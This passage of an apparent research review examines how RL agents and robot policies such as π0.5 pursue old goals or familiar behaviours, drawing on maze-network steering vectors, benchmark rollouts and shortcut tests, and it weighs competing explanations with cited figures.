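| All but cheese to top-right square | 75.9% |
| All but walking distance to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but straight-line distance to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. One of the researchers, posting as monte m, plotted the mouse's success against the cheese's offset from the corner in 10,000 mazes. Success was perfect in the training block and had a clear but non-linear relationship with the offset, though he cautioned that this wasn't direct evidence of causation. The team's first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes one maze in which the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese and another, with the cheese farther from the corner,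 in which it wouldn't go two. We would expect this on the first view, since the attraction to cheese is strongest where the mouse found cheese in training.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is more interesting theoretically. Two squares separated only by a wall can be 20 steps apart on foot, and straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that discounts rewards by the step. Yet Mini and colleagues found that it helped to predict the outcome even after they controlled for walking distance, and concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

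But the evidence for this effect is thin. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and on a second batch of 10,000 rollouts it didn't lower accuracy at all. The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks with training blocks of different sizes. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two distances had negative weights in all 13. The paper describes the sign of this weight as stable, yet prints it as positive in a larger model with six distances, so either the table or the description seems to be wrong. The researchers are more cautious about this distance than about walking distance, which they also tested directly. In a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, a longer walk to the cheese made the network far less likely to turn toward it.

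The three distances cut the regression's errors by more than a third, from 28.6% to 17.6% of rollouts, for an accuracy of 82.4%. No model could remove every error, because the mouse's actions are partly random. I think this is good evidence that the situation affects where the mouse ends up, but much weaker evidence that exactly two goals are involved. The regression has only two outcomes, reaching the cheese and not reaching it, so a mouse that stopped short of both the cheese and the corner counts the same as one that went to the corner. It also leaves out any turns and reversals along the way, because it uses only the endpoint.

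### Maps of action probabilities

Individual rollouts are noisy and cover only part of a maze. Mini and colleagues therefore placed the mouse on every open square in turn and recorded the network's action probabilities there. For each square they drew an arrow with two components:

x = π(right) − π(left)

y = π(up) − π(down)

If the network assigns 60% probability to moving right, 10% to moving left, 20% to moving up and 10% to staying put, the arrow is (0.5, 0.2), which points mostly right and slightly up. Following the arrows from any square shows where the mouse tends to go.

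In the mazes the paper shows, most arrows follow the route toward the upper right, but those near the cheese lead to it. For a study of detours, this is much more useful than the success rate because it shows where the arrows switch from one destination to the other. It also suggests how a network without memory could correct its course late. If the mouse happens to come close enough to the cheese while heading for the corner, it could turn toward the cheese.

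The arrows lose information about hesitation. An even split between left and right gives an arrow of zero length, and so does a 100% probability of staying put, although the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. Showing that two attractions are in balance on a decision square therefore requires the separate action probabilities, not just a short arrow.

### Replacing what the network registers about the cheese

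Maps and regressions only describe behaviour, so to test for a cause, the researchers changed the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the picture to an action. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the picture. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 in which high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

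They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, but the changes when the locations matched suggest that they carry something else as well.

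Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the effect was tiny. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed and by 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team had expected a somewhat stronger effect. One likely reason is that the routes to the cheese and to the corner coincide on many squares, where moving the apparent cheese makes no difference.

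The planted locations also had unequal effects. When the borrowed activations came from a maze with cheese near the upper right, the mouse went to that spot, but when they came from a maze with cheese in the lower right, it usually still went to the upper right. Real cheese far from the corner also attracts the mouse only weakly, which is good evidence that location affects the strength of the attraction itself.

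A cruder edit, setting a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, also often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to the target. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These figures are per step, so at a constant 0.647 the mouse would walk a 10-step route without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

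### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also looked for edits that would make one goal stronger or weaker. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get the "cheese vector", a list of 32,768 numbers. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of a run.

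Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse tended to head for the upper right instead. Turner and colleagues checked that this wasn't just the effect of disturbing the network. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, whereas the cheese vector left it able to navigate. But adding the cheese vector did not change the probability of turning toward the cheese.

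To find a vector for the corner, the researchers edited the maze so that a path reached the extreme top right, then took the difference between the activations for the edited and original mazes. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but to their surprise, subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Turner, who introduced the vector in a separate post, reported that it worked in a range of mazes and could be combined with the cheese vector. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

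The top-right vector made the mouse more likely to take the route to the corner at decision squares, even with the cheese still in the maze. This is evidence that the two goals compete. If the network followed a strict order of priority, such as "go to the cheese if you see it, otherwise go to the corner", a stronger pull toward the corner should make no difference while the cheese is in view.

### Would a contest produce these asymmetries?

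A contest does predict some asymmetry, because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. Suppose the probability of turning toward the cheese is 0.95 in 70% of mazes and 0.10 in the rest, an average of about 0.70. Reducing the strength of the cheese by 2 in the log-odds formula lowers the average to 0.51, and increasing it by 2 raises the average to 0.83. The decrease is larger because the mouse was already nearly certain to turn toward the cheese in most mazes.

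By the same reasoning, strengthening the pull toward the corner can change the mouse's behaviour a lot, while weakening it can change less. So the direction of both asymmetries fits a contest that the cheese usually wins, but their size doesn't. In this example, strengthening the pull toward the cheese still raises the average by 13 percentage points, because the mazes where the mouse prefers the corner leave a lot of room for improvement. Mini and colleagues found that strengthening it had no effect.

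Grietzer suggested a better explanation for the cheese vector, which is that it changes the network's evidence for cheese at one location. Subtracting the vector signals that there is no cheese there, while adding it signals that there definitely is, which adds no information if the network has already detected the cheese. This predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The prediction held, with a tolerance of about two squares. Subtracting the vector also often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though the behaviour differed in a few mazes.

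The same idea applies to the corner. The top-right vector represents an open path to the extreme corner, which the original maze lacks. Adding the vector supplies that path, but subtracting it fails because there is no such path to remove. Treating the vectors as edits to the picture therefore explains both asymmetries. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner, which the vector increases, but that doesn't explain why subtracting the vector fails.

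If the vectors work like edits to the picture, they don't directly measure the strength of a goal. A commenter on the first write-up raised a similar objection, asking why the cheese-tracking channels, which the team had described as part of the mouse's motivation, shouldn't be called its belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward a target that tracks the cheese, and that any such part will look like plain bookkeeping when examined closely. This is a fair defense of the term, but it doesn't settle whether the network weighs two attractions or reacts to one detected object at a time.

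### Neither goal, and the reflex objection

Some rollouts end at neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed the other runs as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the mouse's goals are richer than "get cheese" plus "go to the top right". Even the default drift stops short of the extreme corner in some mazes. This is a problem for the two-goal version of the view, though not for the broader idea that the mouse has several tendencies. But a researcher can always add another tendency to explain a run that doesn't fit, and the broader idea predicts less with each addition.

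A more basic objection is that the maps can be explained without goals. A mouse could follow two rules: step toward any cheese within a few squares, and otherwise keep to corridors that lead up and to the right. Its map would also show a drift toward the corner that gives way near the cheese. The network has no memory, so it carries nothing from one step to the next that could count as a persisting aim.

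Simple versions of these rules fail in a maze, where the route to the upper right may begin by going down and a corridor going up may be a dead end. The network handles such mazes well, so it must use more of the picture than the squares next to the mouse, but a large enough set of local rules could probably do that too. The swapped activations show that a signal about the cheese's location affects the choice at the fork, which is consistent with both accounts. The evidence therefore best supports the first view as a claim about what influences the next action. Whether those influences count as goals depends on how flexibly the network can pursue them, and the poor results for targets far from the corner suggest that this flexibility is limited.

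### Agents that learned several goals

In the cheese maze, training rewarded only reaching the cheese, and the corner became a goal by accident. Some later experiments used agents with several possible goals from the beginning. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger used a simple environment where they could specify some goals, but not others, through an explicit input. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice was often inexplicable. They propose that the agents undergo implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as a command would. The distance between the cheese and the corner could be such a feature. This fits the idea that a goal's strength depends on the situation, but if a feature settles the choice at the start of a run, the goals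 would not compete along the way.

Heist, a game from the same family as the cheese maze, is a clearer example of a learned detour. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. Researchers tested a trained network in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go directly to any of the four objects. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

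To find out how the network represents its targets, they placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and replayed the same steps with a different object at the end of the arm each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, with almost the same pattern over time but at different overall levels, and they found no channels specific to one object. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer was enough to redirect the agent. In the cross-shaped maze, adding 4.8 made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time.

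This complicates the idea that the agent has two attractions, each with its own machinery. In Heist, a single shared signal seems to help determine which object the agent goes to next, and its level rises as the agent collects the keys. The agent can therefore have several destinations without a separate part of the network for each one. These results come mostly from one small network at one stage of training, and the constant may redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

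An experiment in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, supports the reflex objection more directly. A researcher trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of an agent with about 5 million parameters. The probes could predict the agent's likely goals, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well. The experiment therefore provided no evidence that the agent represents its current goal separately from what it sees.

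Changing the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as hunting cows, then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original. The original then performed the task as well as the copy. The researcher interpreted this as strengthening a reflex tied to one goal, and saw no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to a new goal. An agent like this could take a path shaped by several goals even if it never compared them.

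### How earlier training changes later preferences

If old goals compete with new ones, we should be able to predict their strengths from the agent's training history. Brown and Young (2026) try this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained in a second stage to reach another object. The researchers tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

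They assigned each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This has the same form as the contest at the start of the section. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require the agents to be this consistent, since their reward depended on one goal object at a time. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't include them.

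To explain this, Brown and Young built a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn and none are confused with each other, training raises the values of the current goal's features equally until the object reaches a target value.

Suppose that target is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent is then trained on a black cross, the shape already contributes 2, so "cross" and "black" gain only 1 each. The final values are 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. A black cross is worth 4, as intended, but a red cross is worth 5. Given a choice between the two, the agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only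 the black one.

The example reproduces three of the effects that Brown and Young observed: old values persist, shared features become stronger, and this leaves less to be learned about new features. In the full model, some features are also learned faster than others. The full model uses 57 fitted constants for a larger set of 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so the order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has had.

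All of these agents used the same kind of network, and each came from a single training run. The researchers recorded only the first object reached, so a preference of 73% could come from agents that waver between the objects in every episode, or from agents that go straight to the old goal in 73 episodes out of 100 and straight to the new one in the other 27.

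## Second view: the agent selects one familiar behaviour and carries it out

If the second view is right, an agent that ends at its old goal selected that behaviour at the start and usually kept to it. Its path should head toward the old goal from the outset, with little hesitation and no late correction, and stop cleanly there.

A policy of the form π(· | o_t, l) computes each movement afresh and doesn't store a decision. "Selected at the start" therefore has to mean that whatever determines the choice is present at the first step and leads to the same choice at each later step. That is plausible, because the instruction stays constant and each familiar movement takes the arm to a position that the demonstrations of the same task also passed through.

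### Grasping at a missing bottle

*LIBERO-PRO* describes a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the usual spot and tried to grasp the missing bottle. The arm also made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx".

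The researchers also moved objects away from their training positions. Two older policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Even after small displacements, the arm tended to go to the object's old position. In another test, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but when told to do both in one instruction, it failed and replayed parts of familiar movements.

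These cases show that an agent can carry out a familiar movement without the object it is for. They are weaker evidence that a default behaviour overrides a new command, because the arm has no other goal to pursue when the bottle is missing. The observations of grasping and nonsense instructions are also qualitative, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred.

### The fault in the LIBERO-PRO code

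The fault that Chen and colleagues corrected, in which the released code takes the old instruction from a file name, affects only some of the benchmark's conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers change | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The object's appearance | None |
| Position | Where the objects are | None |
| Semantic | The wording of the instruction | The policy receives the original wording, so the test repeats the unchanged suite |
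| Task | The instruction and the goal | The policy receives the old instruction, but the simulator scores the new goal |

The fault can therefore make policies look better than they are at handling new wording and worse than they are at new tasks. It affects any semantic or task result from the unrepaired code, but it is hard to tell which published results used that code. *RageVLA* (2026), a paper on a competing policy, could not determine which source of instructions was used for each entry on the public leaderboard. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports both conditions under the official protocol, so the fault affects its figures if the evaluation used the instruction loader as released. The same is true of the semantic and task results in *LIBERO-PRO* itself.

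The fault could also explain why the policy made its usual movement when given nonsense instructions. If the researchers sent "xxx" through the same code, the policy would have received the original sentence instead. The fault wouldn't explain the grasps at a missing or replaced bottle, since the instruction was supposed to stay the same in those tests.

For π0.5, at least, scores on new tasks remain low after the instructions are corrected. *RageVLA* cites a re-evaluation from an online issue thread, in which the average success rate with the correct instructions was 26%. The corrected rates Chen and colleagues measured on the four suites also average about 26%. *Faster and Better?* (2026), which lists faults in several robot benchmarks, confirms the instruction problem and also reports that some changed scenes load old object positions that don't fit them. This second fault could affect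 conditions in which the instruction stays the same.

This kind of delivery fault is especially problematic for research on defaults, because when a policy receives the old instruction and correctly follows it, the trace looks exactly like a learned default. Researchers should therefore record the instruction that the policy actually received in each rollout.

### Asking for another object in the same scene

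A cleaner test is to keep the scene fixed and instruct the model to act on a different object that is visible and within the arm's reach. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test in the ten scenes of the Object suite, each with its original target and five alternatives, and in six scenes with a real robot. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. A trial counted as "going for" an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to manipulate it.

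| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
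| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would go for the original object about 17% of the time. These policies went for it in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, and mostly completed the old task. This is strong evidence for the second view, because a valid alternative was available in every trial.

The new instruction still had some effect. π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of trials when the instruction asked for it, but in 69.5% when the instruction named something else. Some of that drop comes from trials in which the arm correctly went for the new object, but in about 17% of trials it committed to the old object and then didn't finish. We can't tell from these rates whether it paused or half turned toward the requested object in those trials.

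The same study's results are hard to explain if these policies simply ignore language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with random but mostly grammatical sentences about unrelated things, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal, where the scene alone doesn't identify the task. With random nouns in place of the object names, its success rate on Object was still 96.6%.

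The researchers could also identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. They read that activity at the words of the instruction, one of which names the object, so the result shows that the name reaches the network, but not that the network connects it to anything in the image. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause of the failure.

### What the arm did in 381 rollouts

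Jiang and colleagues asked which of two objects the arm went for. Chen and colleagues asked a broader question: when a request changes, does the arm do the old task, the new one, some other task from training, or nothing coherent? They made 381 test rollouts with π0.5 across the four suites, using the following changes:

- **Goal:** a new verb, a new object, a new destination, several of these at once, or only the first part of the instruction.
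- **Long:** a new object in place of one of the two targets, a new destination, or the whole instruction from another task.
- **Object:** the same instruction, with the target moved or exchanged with another object.
- **Spatial:** a new object name, a new description of where the object is, or a new destination.

An annotator compared each rollout with the original behaviour (the "source" task), the behaviour that the change required and the other trained tasks, then chose one of seven labels. Two meant that the arm clearly or approximately followed the source task, and two meant the same for the changed request. The others were for another trained task, a hybrid of segments from different tasks, and a collapse with no coherent movement. Merging the clear and approximate labels gives five groups:

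| Suite | Rollouts | Source task | Another trained task | Hybrid | Changed request | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In total, 264 rollouts (69%) followed familiar behaviour, and only 4% collapsed. The 101 successes overstate how well the policy follows requests, because 72 of them came from small shifts of the target or reworded locations, two kinds of change that can leave the old movement more or less valid. When these are excluded, 87% of the remaining 291 rollouts followed familiar behaviour and 10% followed the request.

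GR00T N1.7 gave similar results on the same tests. It carried out a familiar behaviour in 73% of rollouts and followed the request in 14%. It collapsed more often, in 13%.

Labels like these depend on judgment, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two agreed on 91% of them about whether the arm followed familiar behaviour. But people can agree by luck, especially when one label is common, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

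κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The reported κ of 0.78 implies a p_e of about 0.58 and means that the observed agreement was 78% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With all seven labels, κ was 0.61, so the main division is fairly reliable but the finer distinctions are less so.

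The researchers also checked the labels against the recorded movements using dynamic time warping. Comparing two paths step by step works poorly if one is slower, so this method stretches time to find the best match. If x_i and y_j are points on the two paths, the cost of matching them up to those points is

D(i, j) = distance(x_i, y_j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

For example, the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 match 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 with a distance of zero. The researchers applied the method to the 99 Goal rollouts the annotator had labelled as the source task or another trained task. In 87 of them, the nearest demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named, which is far above chance with ten tasks to choose from.

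But dynamic time warping doesn't penalise pauses, which limits its use for studying hesitation. The second path in the example pauses for two steps at position 1, and this adds nothing to the measured distance. An arm could stop halfway through a familiar movement for a long time and still match the demonstration perfectly. The human labels don't record pauses either, and they group approximate matches with clear ones. The 381 rollouts are therefore good evidence about which behaviour the arm followed, but weaker evidence that it did so fluently.

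### The instruction as a lookup key

The 59 rollouts that followed another trained task are the most interesting theoretically, because a policy that ignored the instruction should have stayed with the source task. On Goal, when several parts of the instruction changed at once, the arm did another familiar task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The new instruction evidently changed what the arm did, but didn't lead it to the requested task.

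Chen and colleagues explain this with a lookup model. Each trained instruction l_j is a key to a familiar movement. Given an instruction l, the policy finds the nearest key and carries out the movement that goes with it:

k(l) = argmin_j d(f(l), f(l_j))

π_lookup(a | s, l) = π(a | k(l))

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and s is the scene. The policy we want would instead find the object the instruction refers to in the current scene and base its movement on that object.

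Under this model, the same policy can seem both robust and rigid. A paraphrased instruction has the same nearest key, so the old movement still works, and π0.5 succeeded in at least 90.8% of paraphrased episodes on every suite. Swapping two objects also leaves the key unchanged, but the old movement is now wrong, and success fell to between 9.4% and 46.6%. A new instruction may stay nearest to its old key or move closer to another, which produces the two kinds of familiar behaviour in the table.

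Taken literally, this view is too simple. A pure lookup would never succeed after objects were swapped, yet π0.5 did so in 46.6% of Spatial episodes. π0.5 also adjusts its movement to what it sees, and even follows the wrong object when that object moves. The view describes how the policy chooses a task, and vision can still guide the arm afterwards.

To see why training permits a lookup, suppose the bowl in every demonstration is within 1 cm of a point 20 cm to the arm's left. A policy that always reaches for that point has a squared error of at most 1 cm², so it gains almost nothing by looking for the bowl. π0.5 and GR00T learn by a method called flow matching, but the problem is the same. The method mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀ to get a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a, and the network learns to predict a − a₀ from the mixture. The best prediction is

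v* = E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, l]

If the key k(l) almost determines a, replacing s and l with k(l) barely changes this average. A lookup is therefore consistent with training, but this doesn't show that training produces one.

### Reading and replacing the network's task state

If the policy selects a whole task, the selection should leave some trace inside the network. In π0.5, one part of the network processes the images and the instruction, and another part uses the result to generate movements. Chen and colleagues examined the state passed from the first part to the second in 45 Goal rollouts where the arm had done the wrong familiar task. For each rollout, they computed what this state would be under each of the ten trained instructions in the same scene, then ranked the instructions by how closely their states matched the actual one.

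The task that the arm carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. When only the words of the instructions were compared, it ranked first in 22. The state depends on the scene and the instruction, not on the arm's later path, so this suggests that the wrong choice is already present when the network begins to generate a movement.

The researchers then replaced the state to see whether the arm would follow the new one. They used 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target was also present in the first task's scene. The arm worked in the first task's scene with the first task's instruction, but at every call the researchers substituted a state computed from the second task's opening image and instruction. They ran four such rollouts for each pair, along with four controls that kept the first task's state.

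With the planted state, the arm ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the 200 controls. Rollouts within a pair usually had the same outcome. In 25 pairs every rollout ended nearer the second task's object, and in 21 pairs none did. The same experiment on GR00T redirected 121 of 200 rollouts and none of the controls.

This shows that the state causally affects where the arm goes, which the similarity ranking alone couldn't establish. But neither policy ever completed the second task, and with the planted state neither completed the first one either, although all the controls did. A likely reason is that the planted state included an old image and never changed, so the policies lacked an up-to-date view of the scene. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one internal state selects the target, but provides little evidence about whether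 it also selects the whole movement.

### Demonstrations that make a lookup fail

The lookup account also suggests a remedy, which in the bowl example is to add demonstrations with the same instruction but with the bowl 20 cm to the right. No single reach then fits both positions, and the best compromise, halfway between them, has a squared error of about 400 cm². Flow matching can avoid the compromise by learning both movements, but the policy still has to use information from the scene to select the right one.

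Chen and colleagues call their version equivariant counterfactual training. For LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted the scene, transformed the arm's path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the demonstrations that succeeded. They also included each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same training update.

With matched training, π0.5's average success after position swaps rose from 36% to 59%, and its success on changed tasks rose from 21% to 28%. Most of the gain on position swaps came from the new demonstrations. The pairing added 2 to 5 percentage points on three suites and nothing on the Object suite.

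By contrast, using all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them still left success in both conditions at least 34 points below success on the unchanged tasks. On a real arm, the researchers compared policies trained on 400 demonstrations each. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, while the policy trained on four layouts and paired demonstrations succeeded in 35 of 40.

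When the instruction named a new destination on the Spatial suite, the original π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, and the retrained policy did so in 3 of 30. But when the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training mentions the same black bowl, so a policy could fit that suite's data without using the object's name.

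Across all 381 tests, the share of rollouts that followed the request rose from 27% to 48%, while familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. Some of this change could come from a different training method, since training updated every part of the original policy but kept the new policy's language model fixed.

These results are good evidence that the default comes from demonstrations in which the instruction alone is enough. They don't establish when the agent follows the default. A supporter of the first view would expect the same improvement, and could say that the new data strengthened the pull of the requested object.

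### Choosing the right target and completing the movement

If the agent defaults to a familiar behaviour when choosing what to do, failures should come mostly from picking the wrong target rather than from clumsy movement. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by dividing each task into stages and giving two scores. The intent score measures whether the arm attempts the right thing at each stage, such as reaching for the right object. The execution score measures whether it completes the stage, for example by grasping that object.

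The benchmark also makes language necessary during training. Its 75 training tasks share only six kinds of starting scene, so seeing the scene alone leaves as much uncertainty about the task as a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks. In the LIBERO suites, the equivalent number is less than two.

The first group of tasks uses objects that look alike and phrases such as "to the left of". These are the scores for two of the nine policies on that group:

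| What changes from training | π0.5 intent | π0.5 execution | π0 intent | π0 execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Object positions | 45.5% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction, using familiar words in new combinations | 58.0% | 58.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Both | 44.9% | 43.8% | 15.7% | 0.8% |

π0.5's execution scores are almost as high as its intent scores, so when it attempts the right thing, it nearly always succeeds. π0's score of zero after the objects changed places is stronger evidence, because a policy choosing among the objects at random would sometimes be right. A zero means the arm was consistently wrong, as it would be if it always went to the old position. The scores don't record where the arm went, so this explanation is an inference.

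These policies do respond to language. When the instruction was empty, π0.5's average intent score across all the tasks fell from 55.7% to 12.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policies treat an instruction as a shallow label for a task, which is close to the lookup model.

Some failures are physical, though. When the researchers trained π0.5 only on the second group of tasks, its intent score after positions changed was 75.7%, but its execution score was 42.0%. In that case, anyone who counted only completed tasks would blame language for many failures of movement.

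A third group of tasks requires the arm to pass through particular waypoints. With new instructions in a familiar layout, π0.5 scored 30.0% for intent and 29.8% for execution but never completed a task, and none of the other policies completed more than 2%. A plausible explanation is that the new task begins like a trained one, so the arm gets credit for the first stage and then continues along the familiar route. A trace that starts correctly and goes wrong later can therefore come from a single familiar behaviour, with no change of goal.

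### A direct path to the wrong place

In the open grid, the commanded goal is at (8,0) and the habitual location is at (0,8). An agent goes straight up for eight steps and stops at the habitual location, without pausing, reversing or turning toward the commanded goal. Its maximum deviation is 0, because deviation is measured from the straight line to the destination the agent chose. Its path efficiency is 8/8 = 1, unless the researcher first checks whether the agent succeeded. By all of these measures, it does as well as an agent that went directly to the commanded goal.

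A researcher who searches only for detours will therefore miss a pure default. The heading errors show it immediately (90° for the commanded goal and 0° for the habitual location), and so does the endpoint. So it is important to measure each path against both destinations and to include failed rollouts, which efficiency studies often drop.

The same problem could arise with the 264 familiar rollouts that Chen and colleagues found. Only five, the hybrids, combined segments from different tasks, so a search for paths that mix two goals might miss the other 259. Some of those may contain pauses or small detours that the labels don't record, but the arm mostly did one familiar task.

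An agent can also succeed by carrying out a default behaviour that happens to match the request. π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of episodes on the unchanged Spatial tasks, but in 46.6% after an exchange of positions. Many of the smooth, correct movements in the first test were probably the same ones that failed in the second. When the default and the request lead to the same place, no measurement of a successful path can show which one the agent followed.

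## Third view: the same path can have different causes

On the third view, a trace shows where the agent went but not why.

Suppose the butter stood in one spot in every demonstration of a task. Any of these rules would then take the arm to it:

- **Scene shortcut:** go to the place where this scene's task was always done.
- **Instruction shortcut:** go to the place where the named object stood in training.
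- **Visual grounding:** find the named object in the current image and go there.

In the training scene all three lead to the same spot, so no number of rollouts there can tell them apart.

### Why moving the object is not enough

*LIBERO-PRO*'s position test keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of the requested object and another one. Grounding now leads to the object's new position, but both shortcuts lead to the old one, because the scene's task was done where the named object stood. A return to the old position is evidence against grounding, but it doesn't favour either shortcut.

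Zhang and colleagues separated the shortcuts by changing the request while keeping the scene the same. In the Object suite, each task's target is at one of two fixed spots, A or B. Suppose a scene comes from a task whose target was at A. The new request is for an object that was at B whenever it was the target in training, but is at a third spot, C, in this scene.

| Test | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Grounding |
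|---|---|---|---|
| Training scene, usual request | A | A | A |
| Target moved to C, usual request | A | A | C |
| Training scene, request for an object trained at B and now at C | A | B | C |

The choice of object matters because the two shortcuts would agree again if the new object had also been trained at A, and the instruction shortcut would look like grounding if the object stood at B in this scene. The researchers therefore used the five scenes in which a changed request gave three different places.

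### Where six policies first closed the gripper

The measure is the first close, which is the first step at which the gripper command changes from open to closed, and it is assigned to the nearest object. This assignment is rarely in doubt, since the gripper was more than 15 cm from the object's centre in only 71 of the 30,147 reaches in the study's main comparisons. Like an endpoint score, the first close does not record what the arm did on the way to the object.

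These are the results for six policies, with 100 episodes per test for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 for the others:

| Policy | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on it | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed at the requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
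| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 behaved almost identically when the object moved, but they almost always went to different places when the request changed. This is the study's best evidence for the third view, because someone who had run only the position test would have had no reason to suspect that the same behavior had two causes.

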